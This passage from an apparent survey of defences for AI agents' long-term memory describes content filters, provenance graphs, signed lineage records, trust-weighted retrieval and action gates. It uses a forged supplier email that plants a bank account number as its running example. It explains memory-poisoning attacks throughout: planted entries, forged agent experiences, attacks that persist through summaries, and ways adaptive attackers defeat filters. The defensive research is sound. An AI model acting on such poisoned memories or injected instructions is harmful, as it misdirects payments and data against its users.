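Karamchandani and colleagues built SENTINEL, a filter that checks entries as they are written to memory. It looks for suspicious words, doubtful origins and known patterns, then checks entries that resemble the agent's own reasoning for structural signs of forgery. In their tests, it cut the success rate of forged reasoning to as low as 0% and flagged none of 326 harmless records. However, tests that use only fixed attacks overstate a filter's strength. *Proof-of-Execution Memory* reports that SENTINEL lost all its protection once attackers adapted.

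Roy and Basu's MemSentry also considers who wants to store an entry and what damage it could do. It accepts the entry, holds it for a person to review or quarantines it before it reaches memory. The decision rests partly on a risk score, which in slightly simplified notation is

$$R = 0.25(1-T) + 0.30\,r + 0.20\,A + 0.15\,D + 0.10\,B.$$

All the terms lie between 0 and 1:

- $T$ is the trust in the source. It is 0 for an unauthenticated outsider, 0.5 for an authenticated outsider or an unauthenticated insider, and 1 for an authenticated insider.
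- $r$ is the risk of the text's content, according to a classifier. An attempt to suppress security alerts has a high value, and a personal preference has a low one.
- $A$ is high if the entry affects important systems that the person has no permission to change.
- $D$ reflects how much the entry would weaken the organisation's security.
- $B$ is the share of the organisation's systems that the entry could affect, directly or through other systems.

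MemSentry quarantines an entry if $R$ is at least 0.70. Another rule quarantines everything from an unauthenticated outsider, whatever the text says.

Roy and Basu tested the design on 1,000 scenarios written by GPT-4, using 300 of them for the final test. MemSentry caught 100% of the outside attacks with each of four text classifiers, including simple phrase rules, because the source rule would have caught those attacks without a classifier. The reported scores imply that about 13% of the quarantined entries should have been accepted or reviewed.

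The text matters more when the source is an insider. For an authenticated insider, $T$ is 1 and the formula for $D$ gives 0, so $R$ can't exceed 0.60 and MemSentry can send the entry to a reviewer but never quarantines it. To test whether the classifiers could tell a safe request from a dangerous one, Roy and Basu wrote ten pairs of requests with nearly identical wording. In one pair, an engineer makes the same request with and without the asset owner's approval. The best classifier classified both requests correctly in three of the ten pairs, and two of the four classifiers did so in none.

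For the bookkeeping firm, MemSentry would quarantine an unauthenticated supplier email whether it was genuine or forged. An entry from an authenticated supplier would still need review, because automatic acceptance requires $T$ to be above 0.5. This strictness is sensible for bank details but would be tiresome for everything else the assistant learns from email, such as a supplier's opening hours.

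### What filters cost on harmless traffic

Most of what an agent reads is harmless, so a filter should let through nearly all the text it checks. Bhowmik tested the effect of defences on harmless text using LoCoMo, a benchmark of long conversations with questions about them. The experiment used the first 150 turns of five conversations and 255 questions, with three runs for each defence. The conversations contained no attacks, so every block was a false alarm.

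| Defence | How it works | False alarms | Extra tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phrase rules | Search each turn before storage | 0% of turns | 0% |
| Provenance check | Blocks turns that don't come from the user | 0% of turns | 0% |
| Write-time judge | A language model reads each turn before storage | 0.4% of turns | 1.5% |
| Read-time judge | A language model reads each retrieved memory | 2.2% of memories | 3.0% |
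| All four together | | 0.4% of turns, 1.3% of memories | 4.5% |

None of the defences caused a detectable loss of accuracy. Accuracy rose by 4.7 percentage points with the write-time judge, but Bhowmik doesn't count this as a benefit. Blocking one turn changes which memories the system extracts from later turns, and accuracy on a single conversation could move by up to 9 points even when a defence blocked nothing.

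The read-time judge did more harm than its accuracy suggests. It withheld at least one memory from 14.9% of the questions. An annotator who couldn't see how the answers turned out reviewed 50 of the withheld memories, and Bhowmik decided the four cases the annotator was unsure about. They found nothing in the content to justify withholding 48 of them. Of those 48, 26 were relevant to the question, but only three of these withholdings coincided with a change from a correct answer to a wrong one. The agent often had other memories to rely on. The assistant may have only one entry with a supplier's account number, so losing that entry would matter more.

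Bhowmik suggests that the read-time judge made more mistakes because it saw a short memory without the question or the original conversation. This is plausible, but the two judges also had different prompts, so the experiment can't separate the effects of timing and wording. Bhowmik proposes showing the read-time judge the question and the original turn, which would use more tokens, but hasn't tested this.

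The study has other limits. It included no attacks, so it can't show whether the filters' protection would outweigh their drawbacks. The defences were minimal versions of published ideas, and the provenance check could never block anything because LoCoMo doesn't record where turns came from. All the tests used one small model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, and one memory system. The margins of error ranged from 2.4 to 4.6 percentage points, so the tests could have missed a loss of one or two points.

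Other filters and other kinds of text can lead to many more errors on harmless input. In Karunanidhi's tests, two detectors based on the small language model DeBERTa flagged 42.8% of harmless sentences that contained words typical of injections. An agent that does security work would often encounter such sentences. In Wei and colleagues' medical tests, a trained classifier reduced GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on harmless questions from 83.0% to 19.1% in one configuration, while A-MemGuard reduced it to 71.3%.

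## What does a context graph record, and how does distrust spread through it?

Neither a schema nor a content filter is likely to reject a forged account number. It is more informative to know that the number came from an outside email, which stays true however often the assistant copies or summarises it. A context graph preserves this information. Its nodes are sources, memories, decisions and actions, and its edges record which of them influenced which.

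### Two uses of the name

In business, a context graph is a record of decisions and the reasons for them. The venture capital firm Foundation Capital popularised the term in December 2025 with an essay on the newsletter ashugarg, *AI's trillion-dollar opportunity*. In the essay's example, an agent proposes a 20% discount for a customer renewing a contract. Company policy allows at most 10% unless someone approves an exception for service problems. The agent finds three serious incidents, an open complaint threatening cancellation and an earlier case in which a vice-president approved a similar exception. The finance department approves the discount, but the sales database records only the 20% figure. A context graph would also keep the incidents, the complaint, the precedent and the approval, linked to the decision.

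*What is a context graph?*, Htet's guide for the database company Neo4j, describes such a graph as an agent's whole memory. It joins the current conversation, lasting knowledge such as company policies, and a record of how the agent got from evidence to action. The research firm Forrester argues in *We’ve Been Building The Foundation For 40 Years* that companies have long kept partial versions of this graph, and that keeping the records accurate is much harder than storing them. An attacker could make it harder still by planting a false precedent, because a graph that makes past decisions searchable as precedents would return the false one too.

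In security, the graph records influence, so that the runtime can check whether untrusted material contributed to an action. One database could serve both purposes, but the edges mean different things. An edge from an approval to a discount in a business graph means that the approval justified the discount, whereas a security graph links the forged email to the payment merely because the email affected it.

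### From database lineage to agents

Database researchers have long traced query results back to the data behind them. Hou, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *LMLineage*, cite a 2001 tutorial on the subject and point out that this kind of lineage usually tracks files and tables. An agent's operator needs to know which sentences the agent relied on. These are harder to trace than the data behind a database query, which follows fixed rules, because a language model may reword its sources or use them without repeating any of their text.

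W3C, the web's main standards body, later published *PROV-DM* (2013), a general vocabulary for such records. It has three kinds of node. An entity is a thing such as a file or a document. An activity, such as editing a document, happens over a period of time and acts on entities. An agent, in this vocabulary, is any person, organisation or piece of software that bears some responsibility for an activity or an entity. The documentation of prov, a software library for the standard, lists names for the edges, such as "used", "wasGeneratedBy" and "wasDerivedFrom".

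Wang and colleagues extend this vocabulary to nine relations for AI agents and distinguish using an item from depending on it. A runtime can log that the supplier's email was in the context when the assistant wrote a note, which establishes use. The note depended on the email only if the note would have been different without the email, and a log can't show that. Somebody has to test it, for instance by rerunning the step without the email. A graph that treats use as dependence will therefore contain edges for dependencies that don't exist.

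They also distinguish between edges that the runtime recorded, edges that a person or model inferred later, and edges that the agent declared. Sequeira and Iqbal (2026) use declared edges in *Agent-Sentry*. Their software adds fields to every tool call where the agent must report where each argument came from and whether it copied, derived or generated the value. For the supplier's payment, the agent might report that it copied the account number from the email. Sequeira and Iqbal don't fully trust these reports, because the model that writes them has also read the attacker's text.

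### The supplier's payment as a graph

Suppose the bookkeeping assistant summarises its notes about suppliers at the end of March and uses the summary when it pays the invoice in April. The graph would have these nodes:

| Node | Who produced it | Incoming edges |
|---|---|---|
| Email announcing a new account | An outsider | None |
| Note with the new account number | The assistant | From the email |
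| Summary of supplier details | The assistant | From this note and from notes on other suppliers |
| Payment | The assistant | From the summary and from the owner's request |

The path from the email to the payment has three edges, which let the runtime trace the payment back to the outside email. Without them, the assistant's own summary would seem to be the source of the account number. The runtime can also trace the payment back to the owner's request. The payment therefore has both a trusted and an untrusted ancestor, and the runtime needs a rule for combining their trust levels.

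### What MemLineage stores

*Memlineage* (Ouyang and Hou, May 2026) proposed such a rule as part of a memory system that keeps a signed record for every entry. The record's main fields are below, with the March summary as the example.

| Field | Value for the summary |
|---|---|
| Identifier | A unique code |
| Content | The text of the summary |
| Writer | The assistant (the other options are the user, a tool or an outside party) |
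| Source hash | A fingerprint of the original data from which the entry descends |
| Context hash | A fingerprint of the context at the time of writing |
| Trust label | 0 for trusted, 1 for derived from trusted entries, 2 for derived from untrusted ones, 3 for external |
| Parents | The identifiers of the notes the assistant had in view |
| Weights | One attribution weight from 0 to 1 for each parent |
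| Time and nonce | The time of writing and a random value that the software uses only once |
| Signature | A code computed from all the other fields |

Larger numbers in the trust labels mean less trust. The fingerprints are hashes, short codes that change if anyone alters the data behind them. An auditor can use the context hash to check whether a saved copy of the context is genuine, but can't use it to recover a context that nobody saved.

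### What the signature and the log prove

Everyone allowed to write to the memory has a private key and a matching public key. The writer signs each record with the private key, and the runtime checks the signature with the public key when it retrieves the record. Before signing, the software converts the record to a standard byte sequence, so the same record always has the same encoding. If someone later changes the account number, the list of parents or the trust label, the check fails and the runtime drops the record.

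A valid signature shows that the holder of a particular key signed exactly this record. The content and the list of parents may still be wrong, because the signature only shows that nobody has changed them since the writer signed the record. Ouyang and Hou designed their system with this limit in mind. When the assistant summarises a forged email, it really did write the summary, so the signature is as valid as that of any other summary. The guarantee also depends on the keys and the runtime being secure, which Ouyang and Hou assume.

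The log protects the store's history. Ouyang and Hou took its design from a system for auditing website certificates. The software hashes each entry's identifier together with its signature, then combines the hashes in pairs until only one, the root, remains. Removing or changing an old entry would change the root. Someone who has the root can confirm that an entry is in the log from a short series of hashes, without a copy of the whole log. To delete an entry, the runtime adds a marker identifying the entry and the reason for deletion. The original hash stays in place, so nobody can remove a record without leaving a trace.

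The log can't show an event that the software never recorded, such as an email that reached the model by an unmonitored route. It also offers little protection against someone who controls the computer that runs the agent, because MemLineage keeps the root on that computer, where an intruder could replace both the log and the root.

### How a trust label passes to a new entry

When the agent writes a new entry $c$, the runtime calculates its label from the labels of its parents $p$:

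$$\text{trust}(c) = \max_{p \in P_c} \mathbf{1}[w(p,c) > \tau]\cdot\text{trust}(p).$$

$P_c$ is the set of parents, $w(p,c)$ is the attribution weight of parent $p$, and $\tau$ is a threshold the developer chooses. The term in bold is 1 if the weight is above the threshold and 0 otherwise, so the runtime ignores parents with low weights and gives the new entry the worst label among the remaining parents.

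Suppose the March summary has two parents. A note from the owner has label 0 and weight 0.9, and the note based on the supplier's email has label 3 and weight 0.4. With a threshold of 0.3, both parents count and the summary gets label 3. Ten more notes from the owner wouldn't change this, because the rule takes the maximum label, not the average. With a threshold of 0.5, the note based on the email no longer counts and the summary gets label 0. Raising the threshold therefore makes the system less cautious.

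The rule also copies labels unchanged, so a summary of an external document gets label 3, even though the scheme reserves label 2 for entries derived from untrusted material. This happens in one of Ouyang and Hou's tests, but it does not affect their main theoretical result, which treats labels 2 and 3 alike.

This result is called Untrusted-Path Persistence. It applies to a chain of entries $p_0 \to p_1 \to \dots \to p_k$, in which each entry is a parent of the next. If $p_0$ has a label of at least 2 and every weight along the chain is above $\tau$, then $p_k$ also has a label of at least 2. The proof goes one link at a time. Since $p_0$ counts as a parent of $p_1$, the maximum for $p_1$ is at least 2, and the same argument applies to $p_2$ and every later entry. The number of sessions between the links makes no difference, so a summary written a year after the email would still have its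 label.

Conversely, by the same rule, if a derived entry has a label of at least 2, one of the parents that counted must have had such a label, and so on back to an untrusted source. If only one path leads from the email to the payment, a single low weight on that path is enough to remove the label. The theorem's usefulness therefore depends on the weights, and it does not show whether the email was forged.

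### Three ways to estimate a weight

Ouyang and Hou describe three methods:

- **Coarse** gives a weight of 1 to everything in the retrieved memories or tool output when the agent wrote the entry. It needs no model.
- **LMSelfEval** has a separate language model score how much each possible parent influenced the new text. This takes one extra call to a small model for each write.
- **AttnAttr** uses attention, the numbers inside a language model that determine how strongly each token draws on the others. It adds up the attention between the new entry and the parent over all parts of the model. Companies that sell access to their models usually don't expose these numbers. The sum can also exceed 1, so a developer would have to rescale it before applying a threshold.

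The scoring model in LMSelfEval has to read the attacker's text, which could include an instruction to give a low score. To reduce this risk, Ouyang and Hou pass each candidate to the model as a quoted data field, instruct the model to treat it only as data, and limit the length and number of candidates. If the connection to the model fails, their software assigns a low weight, which they describe as safe. But under their own rule, a parent whose weight is below the threshold doesn't count, so assigning a low weight is unsafe unless the threshold is even lower.

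They didn't test AttnAttr, and they tested the rule under LMSelfEval with a script that returned preset weights instead of a real model's scores. Their results show what the rule does with given weights, but not how accurate a real estimate would be.

### Five derivations

In the steepest preset schedule, the weight starts at 0.9 and shrinks by 30% with each derivation, so $w_k = 0.9 \times 0.7^{k-1}$. The table applies this schedule to a longer version of the supplier example, in which the assistant rewrites the account number five times. The email itself has label 3.

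| Derivation | New entry | Weight of its parent | Label at τ = 0.1 | Label at τ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Note on the new account | 0.900 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | Weekly summary | 0.630 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | Monthly summary | 0.441 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | Supplier overview | 0.309 | 3 | 3 |
| 5 | List of payments due | 0.216 | 3 | 0 |

With a threshold of 0.1, the untrusted label reaches the list of payments. If the threshold is 0.3, the label is still passed on at the fourth derivation, but only just, and is lost at the fifth, where the weight of 0.216 is too low. The list then has no parent that counts, so MemLineage treats it as trusted and gives the forged account number the same label as something the owner typed.

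This default is questionable because it gives full trust to entries whose origin the software can no longer trace. Ouyang and Hou note that a developer can make label 2 the default instead, but warn that this would flag more harmless entries.

The label reaches the end of a chain of $K$ derivations whenever the threshold is below the last weight, $0.9 \times 0.7^{K-1}$. These exact ceilings are higher than the ones that Ouyang and Hou's tests suggest:

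| Derivations | Exact ceiling for τ | Highest tested τ at which the label survived |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Below 0.900 | 0.50 |
| 2 | Below 0.630 | 0.50 |
| 3 | Below 0.441 | 0.30 |
| 5 | Below 0.216 | 0.10 |

The difference arises because they tried only seven thresholds: 0, 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.9, 0.99 and 1. They advise a threshold of at most 0.10 for five derivations and 0.30 for three, the highest values on this list that worked. A threshold of 0.2 would also have preserved the label through five derivations. They write in their introduction that a test with one derivation would suggest a ceiling of 0.30, but in their results the label survived one derivation at 0.50.

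If the weights kept falling at this rate, the label would eventually be lost at any threshold above zero. At a threshold of 0.1, it would be lost at the eighth derivation, where the weight is 0.074. But Ouyang and Hou assume this decline, calling it realistic without measuring it in a real model. Each weight compares an entry with its immediate parent, so it isn't obvious why the weight should fall just because the parent is itself a summary. If every weight stayed at 0.9, a threshold of 0.3 would preserve the label through a chain of any length.

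### Marking everything in view or estimating influence

Coarse marking avoids this problem because every weight is 1, so the label survives any number of derivations as long as the threshold is below 1 and the runtime has recorded all the parents.

However, it marks too much as untrusted. Suppose the assistant reads a newsletter, and the owner then mentions that the office will close early on Friday. If the newsletter is still in view when the assistant makes a note of this, the note gets label 3. Later entries written with that note in view also get label 3. Researchers call this spread label creep. After a few months, most of the assistant's memory could be untrusted, and the owner would learn very little from a warning that appears on nearly every action.

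Estimating influence reduces label creep but can miss a real connection. A missing label is the more serious error because it may let a fraudulent payment through, whereas an unnecessary one may take a moment of the owner's attention.

A single weight for a whole entry can also be misleading. The supplier's email might contribute only eight digits to a two-page summary. A model estimating the email's influence on the summary could reasonably score it very low, even though those digits determine where the money goes. Separate weights for separate facts would be better. For high-risk fields such as account numbers, a developer could also mark everything in view, and estimate influence only for the rest, to limit the harm from label creep.

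### Following influence into a later session

Cai, Wen and Tang (2026), in *Ghost in the Agent*, estimate influence at a different moment, after the agent has acted. Their system, NeuroTaint, audits the log of the agent's work. The developer lists the tools whose results an attacker might control, such as an email reader, and the actions that could do harm, such as making a payment. NeuroTaint starts from those actions and looks for a connection to the tools' results.

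NeuroTaint uses a graph of tool calls to trace data to its sources. When the agent saves something to memory, NeuroTaint stores the labels of the original sources with the entry, then restores them when the agent retrieves the entry days later. An audit of an April payment can therefore trace it to a March email, even though the agent handled them in sessions with separate logs.

A restored label shows only that the source could have influenced the action, so NeuroTaint next checks whether the source's content appears there. It looks for a unique marker that it added to the source text, then for copied wording, then for similar meaning, first in the whole document and then in smaller pieces. The forged account number would probably be easy to find, because the assistant would copy it into the payment unchanged.

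Some influence leaves no such trace. In one of Cai and colleagues' examples, a poisoned search result makes an agent send its findings to an outside address instead of using them in its program. The instruction needn't appear in what the agent sends. In such cases, NeuroTaint describes the situation to a language model, with the search result replaced by neutral text, and has it predict whether the agent would still have acted the same way. Nobody reruns the agent to check the prediction.

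Cai and colleagues compared NeuroTaint with FIDES, an earlier system that labels data and checks an agent's actions against a policy while the agent runs. The comparison used 400 scenarios from 20 agent frameworks. In half of the scenarios, an untrusted source was meant to influence the action. Precision is the share of alarms that were correct, recall is the share of real connections found, and F1 combines the two.

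| System | Connections found, of 200 | False alarms, of 200 | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeuroTaint | 187 | 16 | 0.921 | 0.935 | 0.928 |
| FIDES | 108 | 106 | 0.505 | 0.540 | 0.522 |

NeuroTaint did well, but FIDES was a weak baseline. FIDES had an F1 below 0.667, the score of a program that raises an alarm in every scenario, and it raised no alarms at all in four of the frameworks. FIDES treats any path from a source to an action as a connection and loses its labels when a session ends. Cai and colleagues built the scenarios themselves to cover the kinds of influence NeuroTaint was designed to find. On two existing benchmarks, which test for unsafe actions, the systems performed almost identically.

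NeuroTaint's errors may matter more for long-term memory than its overall score suggests. In ten of its 13 misses, the content's meaning had become hard to match, mostly after repeated paraphrasing and in two cases after a transfer between sessions or agents. Recall was lowest with the memory system Mem0, where NeuroTaint found 7 of 10 connections. Most false alarms came from actions on the same topic as an untrusted source, or from facts the model could have produced without that source.

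NeuroTaint's recall also depends on the model running the agent. It fell from 0.935 with GPT-4.1 mini to 0.547 with Claude Opus 4.6, partly because the stronger model sometimes refused to take the harmful action. There was then no connection to find, but the scoring still counted a miss. The audit adds only about a quarter of a second per run, but it happens after the run, when the payment has already gone out.

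### Matching sentences to sources

Hou and colleagues' LMLineage attributes each sentence separately, which would help with the eight digits in a long summary. For every sentence the agent writes, the software finds the passage closest in meaning in each input document, then chooses the best match among them. It uses the similarity as a confidence score and attributes the remainder to the model's own knowledge. In one session, it attributed 72% of a sentence to the user's request and 28% to the model.

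Comparing the new sentence with one passage from each document was more accurate than comparing it with every sentence in the inputs. A web page can contain thousands of sentences and a user's request only two or three, so when every sentence is compared, the page is more likely to contain a close match by chance. The one-passage method identified the right type of source for 66% to 79% of sentences, depending on which model had written the answers, compared with 41% to 57% for the sentence-by-sentence method. It also took about 12 to 15 seconds instead of several minutes. Accuracy was lower in simulated longer sessions, at 55% to 63%. All these tests drew on just ten questions in Chinese.

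The confidence scores would make poor weights for Ouyang and Hou's rule because, for particular types of source, they differed from the actual accuracy by about 45 percentage points on average. Similar meaning also doesn't prove that a note influenced an action. The bookkeeping assistant's memory may hold an old, genuine note about the supplier's account as well as the forged one. The two differ only in their digits, so a search by meaning could attribute the payment to the wrong note. Hou and colleagues leave security uses outside the scope of their work.

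### Recording exact versions

Sulpovar, Konsynski and colleagues (2026), in *ContextNest*, record which documents an agent read and don't try to estimate how much each one mattered. Their system manages a collection of company documents and keeps every version. Each version $n$ has a hash that includes the previous one:

$$h_n = \text{SHA-256}(h_{n-1} : \text{content hash}_n : \text{version}_n : \text{editor}_n : \text{time}_n).$$

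SHA-256 is a standard method for computing hashes. If someone changes an old version or its recorded author, every later hash in the chain stops matching. Each time somebody publishes a document, the system also records the current version of every other document, so an auditor can reconstruct the whole collection as it stood on a given day. Whenever an agent reads a document, the system logs the version, the author and the time. If the firm kept its supplier list in this system, the owner could see which version the assistant had read before the payment, even if somebody had since corrected the list.

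A hash doesn't use a secret key, so an attacker who can rewrite the entire store could recalculate every hash. To detect this, someone has to keep a copy of a recent hash where the attacker can't reach it. The system can also require a person other than the author to approve each version. Sulpovar and colleagues acknowledge that this person may approve misinformation. An employee would do this by adding the forged account number to the list without phoning the supplier.

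The records are less complete for live data, such as messages that an agent fetches from a mailbox. By default, a collection without an approval process keeps only a hash of what the agent fetched. With the approval process switched on, the system also saves the content, but deletes it after 30 days unless someone asks to keep it. The owner pays the supplier's invoice five weeks after the email arrives. By then, the firm could use the hash to confirm that a copy of the email was genuine, but would have to find the copy elsewhere.

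## Can lineage stop a poisoned memory from causing harm, and at what cost?

A trust label can record that the supplier's new account number came from an outside email, but it protects nobody until some part of the system acts on it. Developers have tried three ways of using such labels:

- The runtime can show the label to the model next to the memory and leave the model to decide how far to rely on it.
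- The search can rank untrusted memories lower, so that fewer of them reach the context.
- A gate can check the label before an action. The model may still read the untrusted memory, but the runtime won't carry out a payment that depends on it.

### Lowering a memory's rank

Karunanidhi tested ranking on Aegis, the memory system whose content filter had let in all 360 false memories. Aegis scores each memory $m$ against a query $q$. Leaving out terms for such things as the memory's age, the score is

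$$\text{score}(m) = w_s \cdot \text{sim}(q,m) + w_t \cdot t(m).$$

Here $\text{sim}$ measures how close the memory is to the query in meaning, and $t(m)$ is a trust value, which is 0 for content from an untrusted channel and 0.7 for the user's own conversations. The weights $w_s$ and $w_t$ set how much similarity and trust count. Trust adds $0.7\,w_t$ to the score of a memory from the user's own conversations and nothing to an untrusted one, but the untrusted memory still ranks higher if its similarity is greater by more than $0.7\,w_t / w_s$.

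Aegis's default weights were 0.60 for similarity and 0.15 for trust, so the trust term could overcome a similarity gap of at most 0.175. The false memories reused the wording of the questions, so their similarity scores were 0.32 higher than those of the genuine evidence. Even with the trust term, a false memory ranked first for 87% of the questions. The agent's accuracy was 0.317 with the trust term and 0.300 without it, a difference easily explained by chance.

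Karunanidhi then changed the weights to 0.45 for similarity and 0.35 for trust, which raised the gap to 0.544. False memories now came top for only 2% of questions, and accuracy rose to 0.475. But in this experiment everything untrusted was false, which is not true of a real mailbox. Two further experiments changed what the untrusted label covered:

| Untrusted memories | Accuracy without the trust term | Accuracy with the larger trust weight |
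|---|---|---|
| Only the false ones | 0.300 | 0.475 |
| The false ones and many harmless, irrelevant ones | 0.317 | 0.700 |
| The ones that contain the answers (no false memories) | 0.858 | 0.0417 |

The figure of 0.700 makes the defence look better than it is, because the trust term also removed irrelevant material that might have confused the agent. In the last experiment, the search returned no memory containing an answer to any of the 120 questions. The agent usually said it didn't know, which is safer than giving a false answer but leaves the memory almost useless. A bookkeeping assistant that learns most supplier details from email could lose nearly all of them this way.

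The larger weight may penalize honest senders more than attackers. In the first experiment, false memories still filled 8.8% of the retrieved context, presumably because an attacker can word a message to match the expected question, which a real supplier has no reason to do.

Karunanidhi concludes that no weight would work, because the advantage an attacker can gain is about as large as the ordinary differences in similarity between memories. This is plausible, but the experiments covered only two settings, and a gap just above 0.32 might have lost less of the evidence.

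The proposed alternative, which Karunanidhi hasn't built or tested, is to limit the share of retrieved memories that can be untrusted. Genuine outside evidence could then always compete for some places, but an attacker could never take them all. The size of the limit would matter a great deal. The agent retrieved 15 memories per question, three of them false, so a 20% limit would have changed nothing. Even a strict limit would leave room for one forged account number, which is enough to misdirect a payment.

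### Gates from information-flow control

Gates avoid this problem by checking the action without changing the search. They draw on information-flow control, a method developed in the 1970s for programs that handle data of different sensitivity. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) explains the usual labels. An integrity label marks data as trusted or untrusted, and a confidentiality label marks it as public or secret. When a program combines data, the result takes the more restrictive label, which is the principle behind MemLineage's rule for new entries.

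*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to agents in FIDES, the Microsoft system that Cai and colleagues compared with NeuroTaint. In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to summarise recent emails about a project and send the summary to a manager. One email contains a command to forward private mail to an outsider. Once that email is in the context, the context is untrusted, and ordinary code blocks the agent from sending anything to an external address, even if nothing has recognised the command.

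If applied strictly, this would stop an agent from doing much after it reads its first outside email. FIDES therefore stores untrusted tool results in variables. The acting model receives only a variable's name, which it can pass to another tool without reading the contents. It has to query a typed reader to get any information about the contents.

CaMeL, another system from 2025, also separates a planning model from a reader. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Aligning Provenance with Authorization*, explain that CaMeL plans in a clean context, before any outside text can influence it. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) describes the rest of the system as a policy layer that checks each tool call according to where its data came from. In the case of the supplier's invoice, a forged email can't add a payment to a finished plan. But it can still supply the account number for a payment that the owner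 requested, which only a rule about the number's origin would catch.

With suitable policies, FIDES stopped every attack in the AgentDojo benchmark. With the policy checks off, attacks got through both FIDES and the other designs, so hiding data in variables isn't enough alone. But hiding data does make the checks interfere less with the agent's tasks. With policies in force, FIDES completed 8% more tasks than a basic agent when both used GPT-4o, and 16% more with the reasoning model o1.

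Wang, Li and Tian give less favourable figures. They put FIDES's task completion at about 25%, and they measured 48% for CaMeL with GPT-4o-mini, against 69% for their own system, AuthGraph. AuthGraph specifies which tool may supply each important value. For example, a flight code must come from the flight search, so AuthGraph rejects a code that an attacker planted in a hotel listing. But Wang, Li and Tian leave out attacks in which the proper source is poisoned. If the policy names the supplier's emails as the proper source of account numbers, AuthGraph would accept an account number from a convincing forged email.

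### MemLineage's gate

These systems were built for single tasks, whereas MemLineage's gate can use labels stored weeks earlier. When the runtime retrieves an entry, it wraps the text in markers with its identifier and trust label. Before a sensitive action, the gate reads those markers directly instead of relying on the model's account of which memories it used.

The gate first looks for untrusted memories that supply any of the action's important values. It then applies rules for each tool about who may authorise each value. The recipient of a transfer, for instance, might have to come from a trusted bill or a new request by the user. Ouyang and Hou give the gate five possible verdicts:

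| Verdict | What the gate does | Effect on a payment to the emailed account number |
|---|---|---|
| Allow | Carries out the action | Not available while the number is untrusted |
| Deny | Refuses and tells the agent why | The invoice stays unpaid |
| Require-User | Waits for the user to decide | The owner can check the number |
| Strip-and-Retry | Removes the untrusted memories and has the model try again | The assistant has to find another number |
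| Repair-and-Retry | Replaces the value with one from an authorised source | The money goes to the old account in the supplier list |

The developer decides which response to use when the gate finds a problem. Repair works well if the email is forged, but if the supplier really has changed banks, the gate sends the money to an account that may no longer exist. Asking the owner is slower but handles both cases, as long as the owner can check independently.

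### What MemLineage's tests show

Ouyang and Hou's main test runs three scripted attacks. One imitates AgentPoison and plants entries under a key that the system doesn't recognise. Another imitates MemoryGraft and gets false experiences stored under the agent's own key. The third, which they call sleeper-via-derivation, puts material in an outside document. The agent summarises the document, and the attack takes effect when a later request retrieves the summary.

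| Defence | AgentPoison style | MemoryGraft style | Summarised document |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Signatures only | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Signatures, lineage and gate | Fails | Fails | Fails |

Signatures stop only the attacker who has no valid key, so they would let through the assistant's own note about the forged supplier email.

The script fixes the attacker's text and the agent's behaviour, so every run gives the same result. A test like this can show that the label survives the summary and the gate refuses the action, as designed, but not how often a real model would obey the poisoned text or how often an attacker who adapts to the defence would succeed.

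The evidence from live models is more modest. In one workflow, the agent summarised an outside document in one session and recalled the summary in the next. GPT-5.3-Codex took the harmful action in 5 of 20 trials without a defence and in none of 20 with MemLineage. GPT-5.4 mini took it in 2 of 10 trials without a defence and in none of 10 with MemLineage. GPT-5.2 never attempted the action, so its result doesn't show whether the gate works. With so few trials, the true rate under MemLineage could be as high as 16% for GPT-5.3-Codex and 28% for GPT-5.4 mini.

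Another live test used six combinations of a banking task and an attack from AgentDojo. Ouyang and Hou deliberately made the agent vulnerable by having it treat records in tool output as trusted instructions.

| Response | Attacks that succeeded | User's tasks completed | Calls blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 0 |
| Deny | 0 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 6 |
| Strip-and-Retry | 0 of 6 | 4 of 6 | 31 |
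| Repair-and-Retry | 0 of 6 | 4 of 6 | 4 |

Deny did poorly because refusing a bad payment doesn't get the right one made. Strip-and-Retry did better, but the model kept proposing the same payment. Repair-and-Retry needed far fewer interventions, partly because the researchers gave the gate the correct bill details from the benchmark. A real firm would need its own trusted source for those details. AgentDojo also has no memory that lasts between sessions, so this test evaluates the gate but not lineage tracking.

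The gate blocked nothing in four scripted harmless workflows. In two, the agent acted on trusted memories, and in the other two it only answered questions using outside documents. One would expect false alarms when an agent has to take an important action based on genuine outside information, such as paying a supplier who really has changed banks, but none of the workflows included such a case.

A separate script tested 13 legitimate actions with both trusted and untrusted material in the context. A gate that refused whenever the context contained anything untrusted completed none of them. A gate that checked the source of each value completed nine and still blocked the attacker's value every time. Checking and labelling eight retrieved memories took about 0.7 milliseconds, which is negligible. A gate's main drawbacks are that it refuses some actions and asks the user questions.

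### Matching trust to risk

Xu, Xiao and colleagues (2026) describe a gate called PPMF in *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents*. It requires more trust for riskier actions. A search may rely on an external memory, while opening a saved workflow requires a memory from the user's own history. Sending, deleting, paying or changing a password requires something the user has confirmed.

PPMF also works with single claims. If $q$ is a claim in a memory, such as the supplier's account number, its authority can't exceed that of its least trusted source:

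$$\text{auth}(q) \le \min_{o \,\in\, \text{supp}(q)} \text{auth}(o).$$

Here $\text{supp}(q)$ is the set of observations that support the claim, and a higher value means more authority. Only a recorded confirmation by the user can raise a claim's authority. Because each claim has its own value, a long summary can contain one untrusted account number without making its other contents untrusted. The gate matches the values in a proposed action to claims in memory, by exact identifiers where it can. If several memories match, it uses the least trusted one.

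Xu and colleagues tested PPMF on a local web server with 20 attacks and five harmless tasks. An attack counted only if it changed something, for example by sending an email or deleting a file.

| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| Content filter | 30% | 0% |
| Gate without reliable provenance | 0% | 0% |
| PPMF | 0% | 100% |

The perfect score is due in large part to the design of the test. Every harmless task came with a recorded confirmation and no attack did, so a gate that reads the record correctly will separate them. The test doesn't measure how often a user would have to confirm something in ordinary work.

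On a larger set of cases, PPMF still stopped every attack when 20% of the provenance records were missing, but it allowed only 81.4% of harmless actions. When the researchers forged confirmations in 10% of cases, 8.8% of attacks succeeded. They also tried writing the source into the text of each memory without using a gate. In one set of synthetic attacks, this failed to stop 97% of attacks when Qwen2.5-3B wrote the memories and 100% when Llama 3 8B wrote them.

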